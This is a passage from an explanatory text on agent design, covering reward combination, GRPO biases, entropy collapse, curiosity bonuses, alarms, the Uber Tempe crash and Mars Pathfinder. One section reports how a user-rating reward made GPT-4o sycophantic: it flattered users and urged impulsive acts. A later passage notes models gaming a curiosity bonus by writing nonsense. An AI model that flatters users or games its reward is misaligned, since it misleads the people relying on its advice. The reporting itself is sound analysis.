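Many designers do without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping rewards. Another option is to reduce the shaping reward to zero by the end of training, as in PIES, a method described in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). The bonus can then guide early exploration without determining the final policy's objective.

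### How user ratings made ChatGPT flatter

Language-model developers face the same problem when they combine several scores for one answer. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it aimed to please users at the expense of good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

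The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases in which memory of the user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

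OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave each reward signal, but a made-up example shows how changes that look harmless separately can favour flattery when combined. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, and the flattering answer scores 0.3 higher on user ratings. If user ratings make up a quarter of the total weight, the frank answer gains 0.15 from the primary signal and the flattering answer gains 0.075 from user ratings, so the frank answer scores higher overall. The flattering answer scores higher once the share of user ratings exceeds 40 per cent. Two changes that each raise that share by 10 percentage points would therefore pass separate tests, at 35 per cent, and fail when combined, at 45 per cent.

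Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Such a test relies partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was unlikely to expose a fault in a reward built on those ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy and had no deployment test for it. It released the update because of the user results, and later called that decision wrong.

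By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the earlier model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or personality changes, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It planned an optional trial phase for some updates and said it would give testers' impressions more weight.

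OpenAI's account gives stronger evidence of what the tests missed than of the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no comparison of models trained with and without the new reward. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company emphasized that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Both explanations may be right, since a rating given seconds after an answer can't reflect how the advice turned out.

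### Wrong answers that get longer

A reward can be correct and still have side effects because of the arithmetic that turns it into updates. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question, has two such steps. Let R be the reward of an answer, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm gives every token in the answer (a word or a piece of one) the same advantage:

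A = (R − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

Training then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO divides each token's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer, then adds up the results.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that dividing an answer's advantage by its length in tokens favours long wrong answers over short ones. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens and −0.001 in an answer of 1,000. The model therefore learns to avoid short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. Among right answers, the division favours shorter ones.

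The answers of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth may come from the division. They also found reflective phrases such as "wait" in the base model's answers before any reinforcement learning.

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), drops the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems using each version. Answers grew longer under both as rewards rose, so the bias cannot explain all of the growth. But with GRPO, answers kept growing after rewards began to improve more slowly. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the test problems, while its reasoning performance held up. The comparison removed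 both divisions at once, so it does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

Liu and colleagues found the same bias in older software. All five popular open-source implementations of proximal policy optimization that they checked divided by the length of the answer, although the published formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the step over from pretraining, where every training text fills a context of the same fixed length, so the division only rescales the updates. In reinforcement learning the length varies, so the same division creates an unintended incentive tied to answer length.

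Other researchers have dropped the step too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven further methods that do not normalize by length.

### Dividing by the spread of the group

Dividing by the standard deviation puts groups with different spreads of reward on a common scale, and it also changes how much each question counts. The table shows this for groups of eight answers. The last two columns show the sum of the absolute values of the eight advantages, with and without the division.

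| Right and wrong answers | Advantage of each right and wrong answer | Total with division | Total without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | +1 and −1 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 and 2 | +0.58 and −1.73 | 6.9 | 3 |
| 7 and 1 | +0.38 and −2.65 | 5.3 | 1.75 |
| 8 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues call the result a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions gain weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, goes further and says that GRPO gives the most weight to almost decided questions and very little to contested ones. This is true of the single wrong answer in a group split seven to one, which has the largest advantage in the table, but not of the group as a whole. An evenly split question still has the most influence, though dividing by the standard deviation narrows its lead. A question split seven to one has 44 per cent of that influence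 without the division and 66 per cent with it.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO's update for a group of answers equals the group's standard deviation, which is largest when half the answers are correct. The paper also recounts an earlier result for large groups. If p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, training without dividing by the standard deviation maximizes the average of p, while training with that division maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, apart from the effect of clipping, which limits the size of updates. Under the second objective, an improvement from 98 to 99 per cent counts about four times as much as one from 50 to 51 per cent.

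The extra weight on rare failures is a distortion if the designer wants the highest average score, but it may be welcome in an agent that has to perform routine tasks almost without error.

Some bias remains after dropping the division. If a group's answers are all right or all wrong, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from them, so DAPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves such groups out. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that learning only from mixed groups skews the advantage estimates, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this skew without correcting it. Suppose a model solves a hard question 5 per cent of the time and gives eight answers per group. About two thirds of its groups contain no right answer. In the mixed groups, about 15 per cent of the answers are right, so the group's mean overstates the model's ability threefold. A right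 answer then looks less exceptional than it is, and the model gets too little credit for solving hard questions.

### Entropy collapse

Comparing answers works only if the answers differ. Researchers measure the variety of a policy by its entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. With natural logarithms, four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is 0.17.

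Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy. A model mostly produces tokens that already have a high probability, so training on successful answers mostly makes likely tokens likelier. If there are two possible tokens, raising the likelier one from 90 to 95 per cent lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20, while raising the rarer one from 10 to 20 per cent increases it from 0.33 to 0.50. Whether entropy falls or rises therefore depends on the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage, meaning whether likely tokens tend to have high advantages. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes work that uses this covariance to control entropy, an approach associated with Ganqu Cui and colleagues (2025).

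Learning should lower entropy moderately, since a model that has found a good method should use it more often. Entropy collapse is a fall so early or so deep that the model stops exploring. If a model tries an alternative method a quarter of the time, a group of eight answers has a 90 per cent chance of including it. The chance drops to about 8 per cent if the model tries the method 1 per cent of the time, so training can rarely reinforce the method, even if it is better. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) summarizes theoretical work that also concludes that lost variety leaves less to learn from and lowers final performance.

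*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that entropy depends on the clipping threshold, the amount of training on answers from older versions of the policy, and the diversity of the training data. It attributes entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages and adjusts the weight of these tokens during training to counter it. It also found that models with more severe collapse were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less well. Training that improves a model's answers but collapses its entropy could therefore mislead users who rely on the model's confidence.

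Clipping, a safeguard that keeps updates small, can hold back rare alternatives far more than common ones in absolute terms. Proximal policy optimization and GRPO stop rewarding an increase in a token's probability once that probability has grown by a set proportion, often 20 per cent. Because the limit is proportional, a token at 50 per cent can reach 60 per cent in one round of updates, but a token at 1 per cent can reach only 1.2 per cent.

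### Paying for variety, or for staying close

Clip-Higher counters entropy collapse by raising the upper clipping limit, so that the probabilities of rare tokens can increase faster. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that this prevents collapse but not a later stall in performance. The paper also warns that training can be pushed to the opposite extreme, entropy explosion, where the policy becomes so random that noise overwhelms the learning signal.

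An entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of the entropy to the reward, carries a similar risk because it rewards all randomness, useful or not. Like other small, frequent rewards, it can also add up. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and every token earns 0.01 for each unit of entropy. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, raising the entropy of each token by 0.2 earns 2, twice the reward for a right answer. If the designer averages the bonus over the answer instead, the same change earns only 0.002, which may be too little to prevent collapse.

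More selective methods also have problems. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that the method of Cui and colleagues relies on an unrealistic assumption to estimate changes in entropy, and that it divides tokens into only two classes and may penalize tokens that are informative for exploration too heavily.

Designers can also penalize a model for diverging from its starting version. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is a token's probability in the current model and q is its probability in the starting one. Training on human preferences uses a learned reward model, which is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. The penalty keeps the current model's answers close to them.

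The same penalty can hold back learning because it applies to any change, including improvements. If a model starts with a 10 per cent chance of using the right method, raising that to 90 per cent incurs the same penalty as an equal move towards the wrong one. Computing the penalty also requires keeping the starting model in memory. Liu and colleagues left it out because a program that checks answers against fixed rules stays accurate however much the policy changes. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* also leaves it out, citing evidence that it often has little effect on reasoning tasks or makes results worse.

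Some researchers argue that the penalty also preserves variety, so leaving it out could reduce variety. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) therefore applies the penalty only to low-entropy tokens that are prone to collapse, and most strongly where the covariance is high. This lets the model change freely on other tokens, but a token may have low entropy because only one continuation is correct.

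## Attention, curiosity and alarms

An agent can learn from rewards only about experience it processes, and no agent can process everything. The delivery robot's cameras record more than its processor can analyse, and its memory holds more than it has time to study. Its designer therefore needs rules for which memories it learns from, which places it investigates and which events interrupt its current task. These rules must use little computation, because examining everything closely would use up the computation the designer wants to save. So they rely on a rough sign of importance, such as surprise, and a surprising but useless signal can then capture the agent's attention.

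### Choosing which memories to replay

DQN, a network that learns to play Atari games, stores its last million transitions. Each transition consists of a state, an action, the resulting reward and the next state. The network learns from random samples of these transitions, a technique called experience replay. It revisits each transition eight times on average, often without learning anything from it.

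*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the waste of sampling memory evenly with a row of n states. In each state, one action leads onwards and the other ends the run, and only reaching the end of the row earns a reward. An agent that acts at random succeeds on average once in 2ⁿ runs, so with ten states, its memory holds about a thousand failures for each success. An imaginary agent that always replayed the most useful transition would need exponentially fewer updates than one that sampled evenly.

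A real agent can't know which transition is most useful, so Schaul and colleagues use the size of the prediction error as a substitute. Always replaying the largest error would neglect most of the memory, so they make the choice random. The chance of replaying transition i is

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ p_k^α

where the priority p_i is the size of the transition's last prediction error plus a small constant, and the sum runs over all stored transitions. The exponent α sets how strongly priorities matter. At α = 0, every transition has the same chance.

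Suppose a memory holds 100 transitions. One has an error of 10 because of noise, and the other 99 have errors of 0.1. The table shows how often the agent replays the noisy one if we ignore the small constant.

| Sampling rule | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| Even sampling (α = 0) | 1% |
| α = 0.6 | 14% |
| α = 1 | 50% |
| α = 0.6, with errors limited to 1 | 4% |
| Priority 1/rank, with α = 0.7 | 10% |

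The last rule ranks transitions by error and ignores how large the errors are, so the noisy transition would still get about 10 per cent of samples even if its error were 1,000.

When a transition has a large error because the agent has yet to learn from it, replaying it shrinks the error and lowers its priority. But if the error comes from noise, such as an enormous reward once recorded by a faulty sensor, replaying other transitions from the same situation keeps lowering the estimate. The error therefore stays large, and the agent keeps replaying the faulty transition.

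Frequent replay also distorts what the agent learns, much as frequent patrols distort crime records. Schaul and colleagues correct for this with the same inverse-probability weighting, except that an exponent β sets its strength:

w_i = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

Here N is the number of stored transitions. With α and β both at 1, the noisy transition in the example has a weight of about 0.02 and each of the others a weight of about 2. The agent samples the noisy transition 100 times as often as any other, but each sample counts a hundredth as much. This removes the distortion, but the agent still spends half of its updates on noise.

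Schaul and colleagues apply the full correction only at the end of training because they hypothesize that a small bias matters little before then. With their starting values for this kind of priority, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the noisy transition carries about 5 per cent of the total weight, five times its share under even sampling.

In tests by Schaul and colleagues, prioritized replay improved DQN's score in 41 of 49 Atari games. Added to Double DQN, it roughly doubled the speed of learning. They had expected priorities based on an error's rank to handle outliers better than priorities based on its size, but the two performed similarly, probably because DQN limits rewards and errors to between −1 and 1. The games also contain little randomness, so the results are weak evidence of how the method handles noise. In later Atari tests by van Hasselt and colleagues, this kind of replay made impossible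 value estimates more common.

A transition's priority could instead depend on how much its error has changed since its last replay. For pure noise, this change would average close to zero. Schaul and colleagues tried this approach and found no improvement, but they suspected this was because their games were nearly predictable. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) calls prioritized replay a popular method and the choice of priority a key design decision.

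### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curiosity affects what an agent experiences next. In a task with rare rewards, an agent may wander for a long time without earning any. Designers therefore add a curiosity bonus that the agent computes itself, often from its prediction error. The agent predicts its next observation from its current observation and action, and the bonus is the squared difference between the prediction and the actual observation. Unfamiliar places are hard to predict, so the agent seeks them out.

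In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments with this bonus as their only reward. One version of the agent scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks creates new patterns, while losing returns the agent to a familiar start. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies grew long enough to break the game emulator.

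The bonus fails when an observation stays unpredictable. Suppose the delivery robot gets a bonus of 1 the first time it explores a new corridor, and the bonus halves on each later visit. A screen in the lobby shows 0 or 1 at random. The robot's best prediction is 0.5, so its squared error, and therefore its bonus, is 0.25 every time. From the fourth visit onwards, the robot gets less from the corridor than from the screen. The corridor's bonuses can never total more than 2, which the robot gets from watching the screen for eight steps.

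Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and Burda and colleagues tested it in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the goal. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while one with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

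One defence computes the prediction error only on features that help to predict the agent's own actions, which should filter out a television that changes by itself. In this maze, however, the agent could control the television, and the defence did not prevent the slowdown. Even without true randomness, an agent will keep making errors if its model is too simple for a pattern or if it sees only part of the pattern.

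Burda and colleagues did not see the problem in their games and had to build an environment to show it. A real building has many sources of unpredictability, such as flickering lights and passing crowds, so success in games is weak evidence that a curious robot would explore a building well.

### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

An early remedy rewards the robot for reducing its prediction error, instead of for the error itself. The robot then gets no reward for watching the random screen, because its predictions of the screen never improve. It gets 0.5 for the corridor, then 0.25, and less each time until it has learned to predict the corridor. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this remedy to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

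According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025), the problem was still open more than thirty years later. The paper's method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses a second network to estimate how large the error would have been before the latest update of the agent's model. The bonus is the difference between the logarithms of that estimate and the current error.

The experiment tested several methods on a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, one action froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table gives the percentage of possible combinations of position and speed that the car visited, averaged over five runs.

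| Source of the bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 77 | 67 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91 | 61 |
| Error on features linked to the agent's actions | 91 | 13 |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network | 46 | 28 |

Learning progress held up best under noise, but its 6-point lead over disagreement is small, given standard deviations of 15 and 5. Without noise, it explored less than four of the six alternatives. A designer who chooses it for an environment they expect to be predictable would therefore give up some exploration to guard against noise that may not occur.

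Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove mathematically that pursuing such bonuses perfectly can make exploration worse. In their example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent permanently chooses between two modes. The first inspects the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a colourful display. The second keeps the display on but doesn't reveal the answer. The agent already knows the rule that produces the display's random colours, so watching them teaches it nothing.

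If an agent gets a bonus for surprise, its best policy is to skip the inspection. Both choices yield two bits of surprise at the start, but an agent that skips the inspection then gets another bit from the display at every second step. A bonus for rarely seen observations has the same effect once the agent's reward covers at least 64 steps. An agent that inspects could simulate the display from its known rule, while one that skips the inspection can never be sure that a silent alarm won't ring later.

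Some rewards based on changes in the agent's beliefs do better. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially rules none of them out, better exploration always yields a higher undiscounted total of information gained. These proofs concern ideal policies, and a learning agent may never find the policy that maximises its bonus.

### Curiosity bonuses in language models

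Curiosity bonuses are also used in language-model training to counter entropy collapse. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried counting how often a model produced each kind of reasoning. Most answers fell into the same or neighbouring categories, so the counts hardly distinguished them. The researchers then rewarded answers to which the model had assigned low probability, using the negative average log-probability of each answer's tokens.

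A language model can raise this bonus by writing improbable nonsense, a version of the noisy-television problem in which the model produces the noise itself. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward and reduce its weight during training. If the limit is one third and a wrong answer has a reward of −1, the bonus can raise the total only to about −0.67, so the answer is still penalized. Confident wrong answers receive the largest penalty. An entropy bonus can't make this distinction, because it doesn't depend on which token the model chose.

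Their method improved scores by about 3 percentage points on AIME, a competition-mathematics benchmark. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several other bonuses that researchers now use in language-model training, including random network distillation (the fixed random network in the table above) and measures of how new an answer's meaning is. As of 2026, no form of curiosity has become standard.

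### Alarms and attention filters

An agent also needs to notice events unrelated to its current task. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon considered a system that has many needs but works mainly on one thing at a time. If it always finished one task before considering the next, it would respond too late to a sudden threat. Simon therefore argued that it needs an interruption mechanism, which he linked to emotion.

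Sloman and Croucher (1981) argued in *Why Robots Will Have Emotions* that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs mechanisms that detect urgent problems and can interrupt or alter its other processes (summarized in Sloman, 2004, *What Are Emotion Theories About?*). Sloman calls some of these mechanisms alarms. An alarm has to react quickly, so it matches simple patterns instead of reasoning, and it will sometimes disrupt a process that should have continued. Robots with such mechanisms can therefore enter states that resemble human emotions, even if nobody programs an emotion into them.

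A filter can keep new motives from constantly interrupting the robot's reasoning. *Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) describes a design in which each new motive receives an insistence value, a quick estimate of its importance and urgency. Only a motive whose insistence exceeds a threshold reaches the robot's planner, and the threshold can change with the situation. Suppose the delivery robot's low-battery warning has an insistence of 0.6 and an alert about a person stepping into its path has 0.9. Both reach the planner in an empty corridor, where the threshold is 0.5, but only the alert about the person does when the robot is crossing a busy lobby and the threshold is 0.8.

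A crude rule has to set the insistence value, because reasoning carefully about each motive would use up the time the filter protects. If a loose connector makes the battery gauge read zero once a second, the alarm keeps assigning high insistence to the false reading. The planner may confirm each time that the battery is fine, but the next warning still interrupts it, and enough interruptions can take up all of the processor's time. Beaudoin and colleagues use the term "perturbance" for a state in which insistent motives keep disrupting deliberate thinking and are hard to suppress. They see it in human worry, grief and infatuation.

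### When a by-product is necessary

Even if intelligence requires a mechanism that can produce emotions as a side effect, it does not follow that intelligence requires emotions. Sloman makes this point against the many readers who took him and Croucher to mean that a robot needs emotions to be intelligent. He finds the same mistake in an argument by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who inferred that intelligence needs emotion because damage to the brain's frontal lobes impairs both. The damage might instead affect a mechanism that both depend on. Engineers can make this mistake too, if they switch off a component, lose both a useful effect and a harmful one, and conclude that the useful effect needs the harmful one.

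Several mechanisms in AI agents support Sloman's point, because designers can remove the by-product and the mechanism still does its job. A controller with an integral term avoids winding up if it stops adding errors while the motor is at its limit. A curiosity bonus won't keep an agent staring at a random screen if it rewards learning progress, although this reduced exploration somewhat in the car test.

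Alarms are harder to fix. A filter that blocks repeated battery warnings will also block a true one. The designer can make false alarms rarer but can't eliminate them as long as the alarm has to act on incomplete evidence. An agent that needs such an alarm will therefore always be at risk of being wrongly interrupted, even though these interruptions contribute nothing to its intelligence.

A by-product can also take on a function. The X-15's adaptive controller, for example, used its own small oscillation to set its gain, so removing the oscillation would have disabled the adaptation. Sloman's argument shows that a by-product need not be necessary, but a designer still has to check whether another part of the system depends on it.

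### The Uber crash in Tempe

A rule that prevents false alarms can also suppress a true one. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, reconstructs how the software classified the woman and predicted her path.

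| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
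| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never determined that she was walking across the road. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following a lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. A single position doesn't show which way an object is moving, so after each reclassification the software either treated her as stationary or predicted her path from the typical goal alone. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

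With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent and that avoiding it would require harder braking than its design allowed. This triggered what Uber called action suppression, in which the software withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The car travelled nearly 19 metres during that second.

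The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, braking within the design's limits could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when the operator began to steer, 0.02 seconds before impact.

A simulation by Volvo suggests that late braking could have helped. The car's own emergency braking system was off during the crash because Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's software. In the simulation, it began braking 1.4 seconds before the impact. Volvo tested 20 variations of the woman's movement. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real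 system might have done worse.

The suppression was only one part of the accident. The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. But the software's design made the operator the main safeguard during the second when it withheld braking.

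### False alarms and missed ones

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. A car that brakes hard for no reason can injure its passengers or cause the car behind to hit it. Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its test vehicles in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.

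A simple model shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards. Suppose a car's detector gives each scene a danger score. Scores average 0 for harmless scenes and 2 for real hazards, and are normally distributed within each group with a standard deviation of 1. If the car brakes at any score above 1, it brakes in 16 per cent of harmless scenes and misses 16 per cent of hazards. Raising the threshold to 2 reduces false alarms to 2.3 per cent of harmless scenes, but the car misses half of the hazards.

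Hazards are also rare. If one scene in 10,000 is dangerous, the stricter threshold still produces about 450 false alarms for each hazard it detects. Whether that is too many depends on how much worse it is to miss a hazard than to brake for a false alarm. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the car should brake whenever the chance of a real hazard exceeds about 1 in 1,000. The detector's alarms are right about once in 450 times, so the car should brake for them, even though passengers would probably think the detector was broken.

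Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. If hazards scored around 3 instead of 2, the same threshold of 2 would miss 16 per cent of them instead of half, with no more false alarms. Keeping the woman's earlier positions would have improved the evidence in this way. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. Uber also allowed the software to brake at its full permitted strength to reduce the impact of a collision it can't avoid.

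Waiting for better evidence takes time, but a car can brake gently while it waits. Braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared during a one-second check would reduce its speed by about 7 miles per hour. If the alarm turned out to be false, the passengers would have felt a brief slowdown instead of an emergency stop.

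## Competition for limited resources

The mechanisms in an agent share processor time, memory and sometimes a team of human helpers, and some rule decides which mechanism gets each resource next. Even when that rule works as written, it can leave some of the work undone. For example, a correct alarm can achieve nothing if the processor is busy with other work.

### Priority inversion on Mars Pathfinder

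An operating system usually runs the waiting task with the highest priority. This is meant to protect urgent tasks, but it can fail when an urgent task needs a resource that a less urgent one is holding.

The usual example is a lock, which stops two tasks from changing the same data at once. A task holds the lock while it works, and any other task that needs the lock has to wait. Suppose the delivery robot's low-priority logging task holds a lock and needs 2 more milliseconds to finish, and the high-priority steering task is waiting for that lock. If a medium-priority image compression task then needs 100 milliseconds, it runs ahead of the logging task, and steering waits 102 milliseconds. Engineers call this priority inversion, because image compression has delayed a more urgent task even though it doesn't use the lock.

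The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft landed in July 1997, and its computer then began to reset itself. *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) is an account by the engineer who led the flight software team. The computer exchanged data with its instruments eight times a second. Before setting up each exchange, a top-priority task checked that another high-priority task had finished distributing the previous data. If it hadn't, the computer reset.

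A low-priority task for the weather instrument sometimes held a lock that the distributing task needed. When medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task before it released the lock, the distributing task missed its deadline. A reset lost no data already collected, but it postponed the rest of the day's activities until the next day.

The fix was priority inheritance. A task holding a lock that a more urgent task is waiting for runs at the more urgent task's priority until it releases the lock. In the robot example, logging would finish in 2 milliseconds and steering could go ahead. Pathfinder's operating system offered this option but left it off by default for this lock, to save processing time. The software team had protected several other locks but missed this one, which was inside a library function. The only convenient setting changed every lock of the same kind, so the team tested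 extensively before sending the change to Mars.

The fault appeared only when the weather instrument was collecting data and the medium-priority tasks were heavily loaded. The team had tested the highest data rates it expected, but the rates from the surface were higher. The team had also seen the problem before landing, but could not reproduce it and gave priority to the landing software. Reeves defends that choice because the team had designed the spacecraft to survive resets. After the failures on Mars, engineers ran the same activities repeatedly in the laboratory with a tracing tool running, and reproduced the problem in less than 18 hours.

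Priority inheritance doesn't help a task, like the robot's map update, that starves only because more urgent work keeps arriving. A scheduler can prevent this with ageing, which raises a task's priority the longer it waits. The task then always runs eventually, but it may do so at an inconvenient moment.

### Receive livelock

A computer can also accept so much new work that it has no time to finish any. In many systems, an arriving network packet interrupts the processor, which stops what it is doing to receive the packet. Mogul and Ramakrishnan (1996), in *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel*, studied this problem in computers that forward packets between networks. If packets arrive fast enough, the processor spends all its time receiving them and forwards none, a condition called receive livelock.

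Suppose that receiving a packet takes a sixth of a millisecond, and that checking and forwarding it takes a third. Receiving always comes first.

| Packets arriving per second | Share of time spent receiving | Packets forwarded per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 33% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 50% | 1,500 |
| 4,000 | 67% | 1,000 |
| 6,000 | 100% | 0 |

These invented figures roughly match what Mogul and Ramakrishnan measured on a machine that also ran a program to screen packets. The machine performed poorly above 2,000 packets per second and forwarded none at about 6,000.

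In their remedy, an interrupt only starts a polling routine, which collects packets from each source in turn. Further interrupts stay disabled until the routine has caught up. The network card then drops excess packets before the processor has spent any time on them.

This change alone was not enough. Without a limit on the number of packets per turn, the routine never finished processing incoming packets, so it never got to the outgoing ones, and throughput still fell almost to zero. A quota of 10 to 20 packets per turn solved that. But when the screening program was in use, packets piled up in its queue and the program never got to run. Mogul and Ramakrishnan therefore stopped accepting packets when the queue was 75 per cent full and resumed when it fell to 25 per cent. They also flooded the machine with packets while it was running an ordinary calculation. The machine forwarded packets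 at the full rate, but the calculation made no measurable progress until they capped the share of processor time that packets could use.

Each repair thus exposed another task that had no guaranteed share of the processor. A robot has the same weakness if every camera frame interrupts its planner. Even an attention filter takes time to reject each alert, so enough alerts can overload it.

### Learned rules that slow every step

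Some learning mechanisms permanently add to an agent's workload. Soar, a system intended to be capable of general intelligence, stores its knowledge as if-then rules. When its rules don't determine what to do next, it searches for an answer and then adds a rule, called a chunk, that supplies the answer directly in similar situations. Chunks reduce the number of steps in a task, but Soar checks its rules against the situation at every step, and each new rule adds to that work.

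*The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) measured both effects in eight tasks. The table shows five of these tasks. A step is one action taken by a rule, and the last column compares the total time spent matching rules before and after learning.

| Task | Rules learned | Steps fell by a factor of | Time per step rose by a factor of | Total matching time |
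|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 | 1.1 | 10 times shorter |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5 | 7 | About the same |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 | 17 | 1.2 times longer |
| 2-Queens | 3 | 5.2 | 17 | 3 times longer |
| Magic-square | 5 | 6.6 | 25 | 4 times longer |

A designer who counted only steps would have seen a large improvement in every task. The problem was a few rules that each took a lot of computation to match, rather than the total number of rules. Five rules did more damage in Magic-square than ten did in Syllogisms. Such rules were rare, and Tambe and colleagues found them in only these four tasks among several dozen in Soar's history.

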